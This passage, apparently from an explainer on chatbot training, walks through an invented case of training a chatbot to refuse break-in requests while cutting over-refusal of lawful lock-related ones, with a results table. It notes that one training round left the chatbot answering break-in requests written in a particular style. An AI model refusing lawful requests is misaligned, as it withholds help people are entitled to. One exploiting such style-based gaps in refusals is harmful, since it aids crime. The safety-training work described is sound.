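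One could also try the method on over-refusal by training with an instruction to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. But the instruction would also explain the refusals of harmful requests, so the chatbot might stop refusing those once the instruction was gone. Wichers and colleagues allow for this problem in their theory, and look for instructions that strongly elicit the unwanted trait without eliciting the wanted one.

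### The order of work on a refusal case

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to refuse requests for help committing break-ins. The training set has 1,000 such requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. All the figures in this case are invented.

1. Name the intended feature precisely enough that two people would usually agree on it. Here, the person wants to enter a place they have no right to enter.
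2. List its companions. Words about locks appear in 900 of the break-in requests and only 10 of the ordinary ones. Many break-in requests also mention night-time or avoiding notice.
3. Rank the companions by availability. In this case a short trial run puts lock words first.
4. Add examples that separate the features. The developer has a language model turn 500 break-in requests into lawful ones, such as a request from someone locked out of their own flat, and writes helpful answers to them.
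5. Train the chatbot and keep a copy from before training. Written answers are safer than reinforcement learning at this stage, since they don't depend on what the chatbot already tries.
6. Test it on new requests in which the features conflict, including some that people wrote without a model's help.
7. Add whatever the test shows to be missing, and train again from the saved copy.

The tests give these results:

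| Refused | Original data | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in request with lock words | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Break-in request without lock words | 60% | 58% | 93% |
| Break-in request in the rewriting model's style | 97% | 40% | 95% |
| Lawful request with lock words | 45% | 4% | 6% |

Round one nearly eliminates the refusals of lawful requests, but the chatbot now answers most break-in requests written in the rewriting model's style. A developer who tested only lawful requests would miss this. All 500 new requests had that style and a helpful answer, so the chatbot learned to treat the style as a sign of safety. The chatbot also learned nothing from the new requests about break-ins that don't mention locks.

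For round two, the developer has the same language model reword another 500 break-in requests without changing their purpose, and remove the lock words from half of them. The chatbot learns to refuse all of these. The style now accompanies refusals as often as helpful answers, and the chatbot has 250 more examples of break-in requests without lock words. Refusals of lawful requests rise slightly, from 4% to 6%, and the developer has to decide whether another round is worthwhile. Another round would need new test requests, because the developer chose the latest training examples to correct failures on the old ones.
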